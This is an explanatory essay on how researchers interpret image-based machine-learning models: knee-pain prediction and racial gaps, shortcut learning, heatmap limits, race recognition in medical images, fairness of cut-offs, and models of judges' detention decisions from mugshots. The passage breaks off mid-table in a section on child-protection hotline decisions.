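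The 20% is therefore better evidence for a cause in the knee than the 43%. A network that never trained on a Black patient's X-ray cannot have learned to predict more pain because a patient is Black, yet it still accounted for more than twice as much of the gap as the grades. The 20% may be too low if the missing features are rare in White patients, or too high because clues such as body weight or recruitment site could still have played a part. Training without Black patients and then testing at an unseen site would address the objections about race and recruitment site together.

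### What the heatmap could not name

Pierson and colleagues used occlusion to find out which parts of an X-ray affected the algorithm's prediction. They covered each region of a 32-by-32 grid in turn with a soft-edged grey circle and recorded how much the predicted pain changed. The heatmap they published as a typical example was brightest in and around the space between the thigh bone and the shin bone, where radiologists also look. It did not highlight markings at the edge of the image.

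The heatmap did not show which features of the knee the network used. The researchers call this a central question they could not answer. A bright spot could come from the width of the joint space, the texture of the bone or the outline of a spur. The heatmap also did not show whether a region raised or lowered the predicted pain, and it covered only one patient's X-ray.

The researchers could at least test whether the signal was something radiologists already score. The grade and the 18 other features together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding these features to the formula hardly changed the effect of one point of the network's score, which went from 0.94 to 0.95, so the part of the prediction that the known features could not account for also predicted pain. But radiologists in the original study had scored most of these features only in people who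 developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and Pierson and colleagues assumed that nobody else had them. A small bone spur in an unscored knee would therefore look like an unknown feature in this test.

In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, one outside expert guesses that the network detects places where bone is starting to harden just under the cartilage, and another notes that radiologists have trouble telling textures apart. Radiologists had already scored hardening, among other features, so if that guess is right, the network must be detecting hardening that is subtler than what they record or that is in knees they did not score.

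Later work on pain has mostly identified more image regions that models use. Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, trained a network to predict pain from MRI scans. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review, reports that the network's heatmaps highlighted the space inside the joint. The review also describes an MRI model whose heatmaps showed similar patterns on the thigh bone whether or not the knee was painful. Even a correct location can mislead, because a model may focus on the right region but use the wrong feature, as *Mask of Truth* found with eye photographs.

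More informative methods exist, but they were developed to explain the grade, not pain. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) measures joint space, bone spurs and hardened bone separately and combines them into a grade, so a doctor can check each part. This explains why a knee got grade 3, but it uses only signs that radiologists already know. *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (2025) generates altered X-rays that lie near the boundary between one grade and the next. The same technique might help with pain if researchers used it to generate two versions of a knee X-ray that differed only in what raised the predicted pain. A radiologist could then perhaps name the difference. Researchers would still need to measure that feature in real patients and check whether it accounts for the same part of the gap.

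### Beer, beans and the date of an X-ray

Hill and colleagues trained their own network to predict pain from the same study's X-rays. They cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around one knee, partly to remove markings that could identify the recruitment site. The network accounted for 14% of the variation in pain, close to the 16% that Pierson and colleagues had found with larger images of both knees. Markings at the edge of the X-ray are therefore less likely to explain the earlier result. But Hill and colleagues did not test the racial gap, and most of their patients were also in the earlier study.

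Their network also picked out 404 of the 710 grade 0 knees that hurt more than expected. This count means little unless we know how many painless grade 0 knees the network also flagged. Across all test knees, with a similar pain threshold, it flagged 62% of the painful knees and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. The researchers did not know what in the image had made the difference.

Hill and colleagues argued that the pain a network can predict from an X-ray is a lower bound on the pain that comes from the structure of the knee. A later study by Hill, Peter Schilling and Frances Koback undermines that argument. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, they used X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which nothing in a knee should reveal. The networks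 relied on what researchers call shortcuts, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. One network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Suppose a clinic in a town where few people eat refried beans has an older X-ray machine that produces slightly grainier images. A network that recognises the grain can use it as a shortcut to predict bean-eating better than chance. If the clinic's patients also happen to report more pain, the network can use the grain to predict pain.

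The team had little success removing the shortcuts, because a network that lost one clue would learn another it had not used before. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had also warned that researchers need to prepare X-rays carefully. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the bean network's heatmaps spurious. A heatmap centred on the joint is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a cause of pain there.

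These findings weaken Pierson and colleagues' conclusion but do not refute it. A clue specific to one clinic cannot explain the 31% at unseen sites, and the team adjusted for the date of the visit when they checked that the score predicted pain. But there may be other clues that nobody thought to adjust for. Hill told Dartmouth Health that for models used to discover new medical patterns, "the burden of proof just goes way up". There is good evidence that X-rays contain information related to Black patients' pain that the grades leave out. The evidence that much of the unexplained pain has a physical cause in the knee is weaker, and the best way to strengthen it would be to identify the feature the algorithm is using.

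### Patients outside the original study

Testing the network on patients from other hospitals would also help, since shortcuts often fail there. Research on knee X-rays and scans depends heavily on one source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The 2026 review of models that predict worsening osteoarthritis found that 97% of the studies had trained their models on it and only 27% had tested them on outside data.

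*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable alternative, with 503,261 X-rays of 83,011 patients from four US hospitals. About 40% of the patients are Black, and their average knee pain was 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for White patients. Anyone repeating the comparison of remaining gaps would need better grades, though. The dataset's grades come from a model that was right for about 76% of knees in an earlier test, and nobody has systematically checked them on these patients.

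*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh et al., 2026) used the Emory data to sort 20,030 patients with osteoarthritis into three clusters by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Patients in one cluster typically reported pain of about 8 out of 10, with an average grade of 2.5. Patients in another were older and had a higher average grade of 2.9, but typically reported pain of only 4. Black patients made up 54% of the high-pain cluster and 39% of the whole sample. This confirms in different patients that Black people more often have pain out of proportion to the grade. The analysis used the grades and not the images, so it could not test whether something else in the X-rays explains the pain.

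### Who would qualify for surgery

Pierson and colleagues also simulated the effect of using the network's score to decide who is eligible for a knee replacement. In their version of current practice, a knee qualifies if the patient reports severe pain and the grade is at least 3. They replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely diseased. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. Among patients with lower incomes, eligibility rose from 10% to 13%.

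Some of this increase is built into the simulation. The network learned to predict pain, so the knees it scores as severe are more often the ones that hurt, and more knees meet both conditions. Black patients have severe pain more often than others, so they gain more from the change. The researchers call the analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or how patients would fare. Formal US guidelines require only some visible damage, although in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery.

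People whose pain exceeds their grade do seem to miss out on surgery. In the Emory data, patients in the high-pain cluster later had knee replacements at a lower rate than those in the older cluster, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. But surgery would help them only if their pain comes from the part of the joint that the surgeon replaces. If the network had raised a patient's score because it detected the patient's race, the surgeon could remove a joint that was not causing the pain.

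*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) points out that Pierson and colleagues offer no causal explanation for attributing the gap to the knee. Grote and Keeling still argue that doctors may use an algorithm that is more accurate for Black patients than for White ones, as long as the doctors' final decisions are fair to both. This requires doctors to notice and correct the algorithm's errors, which Grote and Keeling admit is difficult when nobody can tell how the algorithm reached its result.

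## Chest and eye images: heatmaps and the patient's race

The worry that the knee-pain network might recognise patients' race goes back to 2022, when the radiologist Judy Gichoya and her colleagues published *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The networks they trained predicted patients' self-reported race with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

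The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a network scores how likely each patient is to be Black. It gives three Black patients 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three patients who aren't Black 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a Black patient with one who isn't, and the Black patient has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

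In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues asked three radiologists with over ten years' experience to guess patients' race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than chance, but a simple classifier that used the activations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

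### Ruling out the obvious explanations

Average body mass, breast density and rates of disease differ between racial groups, so a network might be using one of these to predict race. If so, a model given only that information should predict race about as well as the network does. Gichoya and her colleagues tested this for several such factors.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
| --- | --- |
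| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at most |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |

The networks also recognised race among patients of similar body mass and among patients with no recorded disease. They still did so after the researchers removed the brightest pixels, where bone appears.

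Networks kept much of their ability to recognise race when the X-rays were degraded. A high-pass filter removes the broad shapes from an image and keeps the fine texture, and networks still recognised race in filtered X-rays where no anatomy was visible. A low-pass filter does the reverse, and performance fell sharply only once the images were badly blurred. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. The researchers also divided the X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases one square alone was almost as good as the whole image.

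Each test rules out one factor as the whole explanation, but many small differences could still explain the result together. The combined model that reached 0.65 used only a few measurements from patients' records, and an X-ray shows far more about a person's build than body mass index does.

### How a heatmap is computed

Heatmaps seem well suited to showing which parts of an image a network uses. Most methods produce them by either computing gradients or covering parts of the image.

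The gradient at a pixel is the change in the network's score per unit of brightness added to that pixel:

heat at pixel i = |∂score / ∂xᵢ|

In a basic gradient heatmap, one pixel is ten times as hot as another if brightening it slightly changes the score by ten times as much. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* describes this basic version and later ones, such as Grad-CAM, that combine gradients with the network's activations. Grad-CAM usually takes its activations from a late layer, where each position summarises a whole patch of the image, so its heatmaps are coarse. Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes to the image, which may not move the score when the network's confidence is already very high.

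Covering methods make larger changes. The simplest is occlusion, in which a grey patch slides over the image, as in the knee study. RISE hides many random parts of the image at once and repeats this with different random masks. As *A Novel Method for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Artificial Intelligence* explains, it then adds up the masks, weighting each by the score that the network gave the masked image. Dividing by the number of masks that left a pixel visible gives an average:

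heat at pixel i = average score over the masks that leave pixel i visible

If the score averages 0.8 when the collarbone is visible and 0.6 when the lower ribs are, the collarbone is hotter on the heatmap. RISE needs no access to the network's internals, but it has to run the network once for every mask.

### Heatmaps of race

In *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) applied eight heatmap methods to a network that predicts race from chest X-rays. If a heatmap marks the region that matters, the network should be able to predict race from that region alone, and removing the region should lead it to predict wrongly. When the marked region covered 30% of the image, only RISE passed both checks.

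RISE's success locates the signal only roughly, since 30% of a chest X-ray is a large area. Removing that much also makes the image unlike those the network was trained on, which may cause errors whatever the region contained. In the 2022 study, covering the regions marked on heatmaps lowered the AUC for race, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image also contained information about race. Konate and colleagues advise caution with heatmaps in medicine, partly because nobody can mark the correct answer for comparison. Even where doctors can mark it, as with visible disease, heatmaps are worse than human experts at finding it, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

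Some arithmetic shows why a spread-out signal is so hard to map. Suppose an X-ray contains many independent clues to race, each as weak as body mass index (0.55). If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

AUC = Φ(d√n / √2)

Here n is the number of clues, d is the distance in standard deviations between the groups' averages on one clue, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A clue with an AUC of 0.55 on its own has a d of 0.18, and about 170 such clues together reach 0.95. Removing one lowers the AUC by less than 0.001, and removing a ninth of them lowers it only to 0.94.

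The real signal seems even harder to locate. In this calculation, a single square with a ninth of the clues would reach only about 0.71, but single squares of real X-rays did almost as well as whole ones, so the same clue must be present in most parts of the image. Sliding a patch over such an image reveals almost nothing, because the clue it covers is still visible elsewhere. Heatmap software usually rescales its results so that the highest value gets the brightest colour, which can make tiny random differences look like a hot spot.

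Suppose a network relies on the average brightness of the whole X-ray. Every pixel contributes equally to an average, so a correct heatmap would have the same colour everywhere. An investigator could not tell from it that the network was relying on brightness.

### Brightness, camera position and insurance

Researchers have learned more by naming a possible cause and testing it. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether brightness could reveal a patient's race, using 298,827 images. For each image, they calculated the share of pixels at each of 255 grey levels and discarded everything else, including where the pixels were. From these shares alone, a neural network distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.69, and an ensemble of decision trees distinguished Black patients from everyone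 else with an AUC of 0.77. Black patients' images had more pixels in a dark range that includes skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone.

The 0.77 probably overstates how well brightness predicts race, because a model trained on images from several hospitals can improve its guesses by recognising the hospital. In the public dataset MIMIC-CXR, which supplied about two-thirds of the images, about 18% of images were of Black patients, compared with over a third of those from Emory University. On the same task, decision trees trained on one institution's images reached at most 0.73, and those trained on MIMIC-CXR reached only 0.60.

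Burns and colleagues also tried to rule out the X-ray machine as the cause. On images from one model of machine, the neural network that used brightness counts separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.75 at a fixed voltage and 0.68 within a fixed range of exposures. With both restrictions, the AUC fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, so the counts may partly reflect machine settings. Networks that used the full images kept an AUC of 0.99 under all the restrictions, so brightness counts are at most a small part of the explanation.

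Patients who can stand usually have a chest X-ray taken from back to front, while those too ill to stand often have it taken from front to back, with a portable machine at the bedside. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter (2024) found technical factors such as the view to be major contributors to race recognition. To correct for the view, Lotter then chose a separate cut-off for each one. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), this reduced the difference between racial groups in missed diagnoses.

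In an invented example, a network uses the same cut-off for all X-rays and misses 30% of the sick patients X-rayed standing and 10% of those X-rayed in bed. If 60% of sick Black patients and 40% of sick White patients were X-rayed standing, the network misses 22% of the Black patients and 18% of the White ones. With separate cut-offs for standing and bed X-rays, each set to miss 20% of sick patients, it misses 20% of both racial groups. This correction doesn't require knowing a patient's race. It is also better evidence about the cause than a heatmap, because adjusting for the suspected factor removed the gap.

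In March 2026, Sutariya and Petersen tested whether removing the area around the lungs from chest X-rays makes race harder to recognise. They trained networks to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, then trained a final layer to predict race from the features each network had learned. One set received images cropped to a box around the lungs, and another received images with most of the area outside the lungs blacked out.

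| Images | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, other hospital | Disease AUC, other hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cropped | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Blacked out | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to recognise at the other hospital with hardly any loss in diagnostic performance. But at the original hospital, race was as easy to recognise as before. The change at the other hospital may mean only that the layer trained to recognise race transferred less well to new images.

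**Insurance.** X-rays also contain information about patients' circumstances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict whether American patients had public or private insurance. They used only X-rays with no recorded disease, and excluded patients aged 65 or over because older Americans generally have public insurance whatever their income. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. A model using only age, race and sex reached 0.59. A network trained only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR did almost as well as one trained on everyone.

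This signal was also spread across the image. With one of the nine squares blacked out, the AUC stayed between 0.65 and 0.67, and with only one square visible it was between 0.59 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care may leave traces in the body. They base this partly on the result being strongest in a dataset from a single hospital. But a hospital's emergency department and outpatient clinic can use different machines, and may see patients with different insurance. Comparing patients X-rayed on the same machine would help separate these explanations.

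### Similar heatmaps, unequal detection

Heatmaps might still help explain a group gap if they showed that a network uses different parts of the image for different groups. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, August 2026) tested this on photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. The network checked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detected, was 77% for patients of Indian origin and 54% for White patients.

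They averaged the heatmaps for each ethnic group and scored how similar two groups' averages were:

consistency = 1 − JS(average map of group 1, average map of group 2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that do not overlap. Each group's average consistency with the other groups was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one heatmap method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with another. Consistency varied by only 0.03 between groups with each method, although sensitivity varied by 23 points. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network relies on broadly similar visual evidence in all groups.

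The two numbers are on different scales, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. Suppose one group's average map has 60% of its heat in the left half of the eye and 40% in the right, and another group's has the reverse. The maps differ in where they place a fifth of the heat, but the consistency score is still 0.97.

The design also made differences hard to find. Djoumessi and Berens used only images that the network had classified correctly, which excluded the missed cases that cause the gap in sensitivity. The maps had 16 by 16 cells, but early retinopathy can consist of tiny spots. Averaging the maps of many eyes also blurs them, because the spots appear in different places in different people.

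Differences in disease severity may explain part of the gap, and the heatmaps could not show this. In the study, 31% of diseased eyes from patients of Indian origin had the mildest grade, compared with 46% of those from White patients. Mild disease is harder to see, so a network that worked equally well for both groups within each grade would still miss a larger share of the diseased eyes from White patients. Severity cannot be the whole explanation, because 49% of the diseased eyes from Asian patients had the mildest grade and the network still detected 68% of them. Comparing sensitivity within each grade would show how much of the gap remains.

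### Recognising race and using it

A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis, but there is concern that it might, partly because rates of missed diagnoses differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often networks wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy. In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, this happened more often to patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Healthy patients in these groups were less often wrongly labelled as sick, so the networks were not simply less accurate for these groups. The reference labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so they may also contain the radiologists' own missed diagnoses.

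In a 2025 comparison, Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between patient groups in missed diagnoses for CheXzero than for radiologists who read the same images. The finding for race is based on few patients. The CheXpert test set had 666 images, and only about 5% of the images in the full dataset come from Black patients, so the test set may have included fewer than 40 images from Black patients.

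Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of models with different settings. Models whose activations could be used to predict race more accurately tended to have larger gaps between Black and White patients in how often they missed fluid around the lungs, with a correlation of 0.71. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. Training methods designed to stop models from using race or age as a shortcut narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. These results are what one would expect if the models used such shortcuts, but a correlation between models cannot establish that they did. For example, relying heavily on the camera position could both make race easier to predict from a model's activations and widen its gaps.

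The improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness at the original hospital was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. A gap between patient groups therefore depends on a hospital's patients and images as well as on the network.

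Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, looked for ways to tell whether a network uses what it encodes. Sutariya and Petersen report from this work that networks trained to diagnose disease revealed about as much about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. If race were a useful shortcut, we would expect learning to diagnose to make the networks noticeably better at recognising it. The comparison is therefore evidence that they make little use of race.

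Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried removing the information. Each of their six main models converts an X-ray into a list of numbers. They fitted a formula that predicts each number from the patient's race, subtracted the prediction, and retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left:

dependence on race = AUC with the original numbers − AUC after the subtraction

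The original numbers predicted whether a patient was Black or White with an AUC of 0.83, but removing information about race from them lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the numbers (0.77), yet removing information about it lowered the AUC by 0.018, 12 times as much.

The subtraction removes only the part of the signal that a weighted sum can capture, and a small neural network still predicted race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on five characteristics with a method that removes more complex patterns, and race and sex still mattered least. The AUC for all patients can also hide a shift in one group's scores. If a network scored every Black patient slightly too low, the overall ranking would barely change, but more of the sick Black patients would fall below the cut-off.

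Lotfinia and colleagues found this kind of shift. They compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals, and none ranked sick and healthy patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. But at the shared cut-off, false-alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed diagnoses. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically had a false-alarm rate of 13% and detected 50% of disease for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients.

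The gap was about as large when the researchers replaced the trained image network with one whose weights were random, so the gap can appear even if the network has not learned to recognise race. Race may still have played a part, because even a random network passes on information such as brightness, which the disease classifier could use. But removing race had only a small effect, and the two results together make the cut-off and differences between the groups' patients and images more likely causes than a learned racial shortcut.

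Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's cut-off before retraining a model, though they did not test new cut-offs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate cut-offs by race because self-reported race can be inconsistent, and because small groups, such as young Hispanic women on Medicaid, contain too few patients to set a reliable cut-off. Cut-offs by camera position avoid both problems, since a hospital needs to know only how it took the image.

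## Judges and child-protection workers: modelling human decisions to compare them with an algorithm's

When an algorithm and a professional reach different results, the cause may lie with the professional as much as with the algorithm. Researchers can study professionals by training one model to predict their decisions and another to predict what happened afterwards, then examining the cases where the two models disagree.

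In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision depends on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. A decision model estimates the probability that the judge detains the defendant, and an outcome model estimates the probability of a new arrest. Suppose the decision model gives 22-year-olds a 40% chance of detention and 45-year-olds 15%, while the outcome model gives both the same risk. Judges may be overestimating the risk from young defendants. But they may also have jailed the most dangerous young defendants, in which case nobody knows what they would have done if released.

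### Predicting detention from a photograph

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, modelled judges' detention decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using 51,751 arrests from 2017 to early 2020. Judges detained the defendant in about 23% of these cases. One model predicted detention from the charge, prior record, age and sex, and a neural network predicted it from the defendant's mugshot. A weighted average combined the two predictions.

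On 9,604 arrests not used in training, the combined model distinguished detained from released defendants with an AUC of 0.78. A model using only the photograph reached 0.625, achieving 45% of the combined model's improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.28). It explained 3% of the variation in decisions, which is 27% of the 11% that the combined model explained. Both comparisons include any information the photograph shares with the file. For instance, a network can recognise sex from a face, and sex was also an input to the model based on the file.

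| Defendants compared | Difference in detention rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Highest and lowest quarter by the photograph's prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Arrested for violent and non-violent crimes | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarter by skin tone | 4.3 |

This comparison favours the photograph, because the network learned to combine anything in a face that separates detained from released defendants. Even so, judges are supposed to consider the charge and not the face.

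Ludwig and Mullainathan next checked whether the network's predictions merely reflected known influences. Sex alone explained 19.5% of the variation in the predictions, and adding age, race and skin tone raised this only to 20.4%. They also paid people to rate the photographs for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, which earlier psychology research had linked to people's judgements of others. Adding these ratings and people's guesses about whom the judge would detain raised the share to 22.3%. When shown two defendants of the same sex, race and approximate age, people picked the detained one 51.4% of the time, little better than chance.

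The study also tested how well the network's predictions explained judges' actual decisions, because the rest of those predictions could have been error. The known factors together explained 1.6% of the variation in decisions, the network's predictions explained 3.3%, and both together explained 3.8%. Most of what the network had found was therefore separate from the known factors. This comparison did not adjust for the charge or the prior record, so some of the signal may still come from the case. For example, someone arrested after a fight may look worse in the photograph.

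### Naming the difference between two faces

As with the knee X-rays, a heatmap would not have identified the feature behind the predictions. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that predicted age, it highlighted almost the whole face.

The researchers instead generated pairs of faces. Adjusting pixels directly to raise predicted detention soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face, so they trained a generative adversarial network on the arrest photographs. In this method, one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real photographs, and training continues until the generated faces look realistic. Each face corresponds to a list of numbers, and similar lists produce similar faces. Starting from a random face, the researchers changed its list in small steps that raised or lowered predicted detention. The two faces in one resulting pair looked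 much alike but had predicted detention rates of 13% and 41%.

They first tried the procedure on age, where the right answer was known. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Each of 54 participants saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face had the higher predicted detention rate, and learned the answer each time. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. They then described the difference in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the study's findings grouped the descriptions. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

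Grooming had dominated the earlier pairs, so to find another trait, the researchers matched each detained defendant with a released one who was similar in grooming and skin tone. They trained a new network on the matched photographs, where grooming could no longer help it predict detention. About 22% of the comments on the new pairs concerned how heavy or full the face was.

### Testing the named traits

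Participants might have imagined these differences, so other people rated the real photographs for each trait on a nine-point scale. The table shows the change in detention in percentage points.

| Trait | Predicted detention, per standard deviation | Actual detention, per standard deviation | Actual detention, highest against lowest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-groomed | −1.7 | −2.0 | −5.5 |
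| Heavy-faced | −2.2 | −2.8 | −7.0 |

Judges released better-groomed and heavier-faced defendants more often. For each trait, release rates differed more between the top and bottom quarters of defendants than between those facing violent and non-violent charges. But the two traits together explained only 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions. Adding them raised the explained share of the variation in the network's predictions from 22% to 27%, so most of what the network used remains unidentified. The evidence is weaker for grooming than for heaviness. After adjusting for facial heaviness and the known factors, the association between grooming and detention fell by half and was only marginally significant, while the association with heaviness hardly changed.

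The researchers set aside another 19,009 arrests and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings were similar in those cases, so they are unlikely to have come from trying many models until one happened to fit.

Fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not seem to know about the two traits. When asked what sways judges, they mentioned race but nothing else about appearance. Their forecasts from photographs were about as accurate as the network's but relied on different information: the forecasts explained 1.65% of the variation in decisions, the network's predictions 1.66%, and both together 3.38%, close to the sum. These figures are imprecise because there were only 360 forecasts.

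None of this shows that judges react to the traits themselves. In another experiment, people acting as judges saw criminal records alongside photographs that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, the details of the case could not explain the effect, but the participants were not judges.

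### Were the judges wrong?

A judge who reacts to a face might still be responding to real risk. Testing this requires knowing which defendants were rearrested after release, but the data show this only for those whom a judge released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In Mecklenburg County, police rearrested about a third of those released, or 25% of all defendants. If judges had released everyone, the rearrest rate could have been between 25%, if none of the detained defendants would have been rearrested, and 48%, if all of them would have been.

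Judges also have information that the data lack, such as the police officer's written account and what people said in court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the officer's account describes 30 of them as having threatened a witness. The judge detains those 30 and releases the other 70, and police later rearrest seven of those released. An outcome model trained on the released defendants gives all 100 a risk score of 10%. If 18 of the 30 detained defendants would have offended again, the judge was right to treat them differently, but the model's scores make it seem that the judge jailed 30 low-risk people.

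Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to estimate whether such hidden risk could explain their result. Judges detained defendants 7.0 percentage points more often when the detention rate predicted from the photograph was 10 points higher, and 6.1 points more often when predicted rearrest risk was 10 points higher. If judges were using the face only as a sign of risk, a 10-point difference in the photograph's prediction would have to correspond to 7.0/0.61, or 11.4, extra points of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 6.1. For the average over all defendants to reach 11.4, it would have to correspond to 28.8 points among detained defendants, nearly five times as much as among those released.

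They consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. The calculation assumes that judges respond equally strongly to risk wherever they see it. It also uses arrests to measure crime, although police may react to faces too.

**Judges assigned by chance.** In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that courts often assign cases more or less by chance and that some judges release more people than others. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom police rearrest 180. The strict judge releases 800, of whom police rearrest 144. Researchers can use an algorithm to choose 100 more defendants to detain from the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known. If 50 of those 100 were rearrested, 130 rearrests remain among the other 800, compared with the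 strict judge's 144, so the algorithm chose the extra 100 better than the strict judge did.

This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it relies on assumptions. The two judges' cases must be comparable. The lenient judge must also be no better than the strict one at using unrecorded information to pick the first 100 defendants to detain, or the algorithm gets credit for the lenient judge's skill. The comparison can only evaluate detaining more people than the lenient judge did, because the defendants that judge jailed have no observed outcome.

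Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They then modelled the judges' decisions to find out why the judges did worse, and concluded that judges seem to treat noise as a signal of risk. This conclusion describes judges' decisions as a whole and cannot be used to identify which individual detentions were mistakes.

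Researchers can conclude less from the data when they cannot compare judges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what they can still learn about whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions. If the decision-maker may have seen information missing from the data, researchers can obtain only a range of possible answers, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. To get a single answer, they have to assume that released and detained defendants with the same recorded details would have had the same outcomes on average, which is false in the example of the threatened witnesses. They must also assume that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

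### Why hotline workers and an outcome model disagree

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers receive about 15,000 calls a year and decide which a social worker should investigate. The county gives these workers a risk score from a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Outcome data are again incomplete, because the county learns the outcomes only of calls it investigates.

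The table adapts their list of reasons why a decision model and an outcome model may disagree. Each row gives a possible explanation that doesn't require the humans to be wrong. "Yes" means investigating a call or detaining a defendant. Outcomes are available only after a yes for hotline calls and only after a no in bail cases.

| Predicted decision | Predicted outcome | Outcomes recorded only after a yes | Outcomes recorded only after a no |
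| --- | --- | --- | --- |
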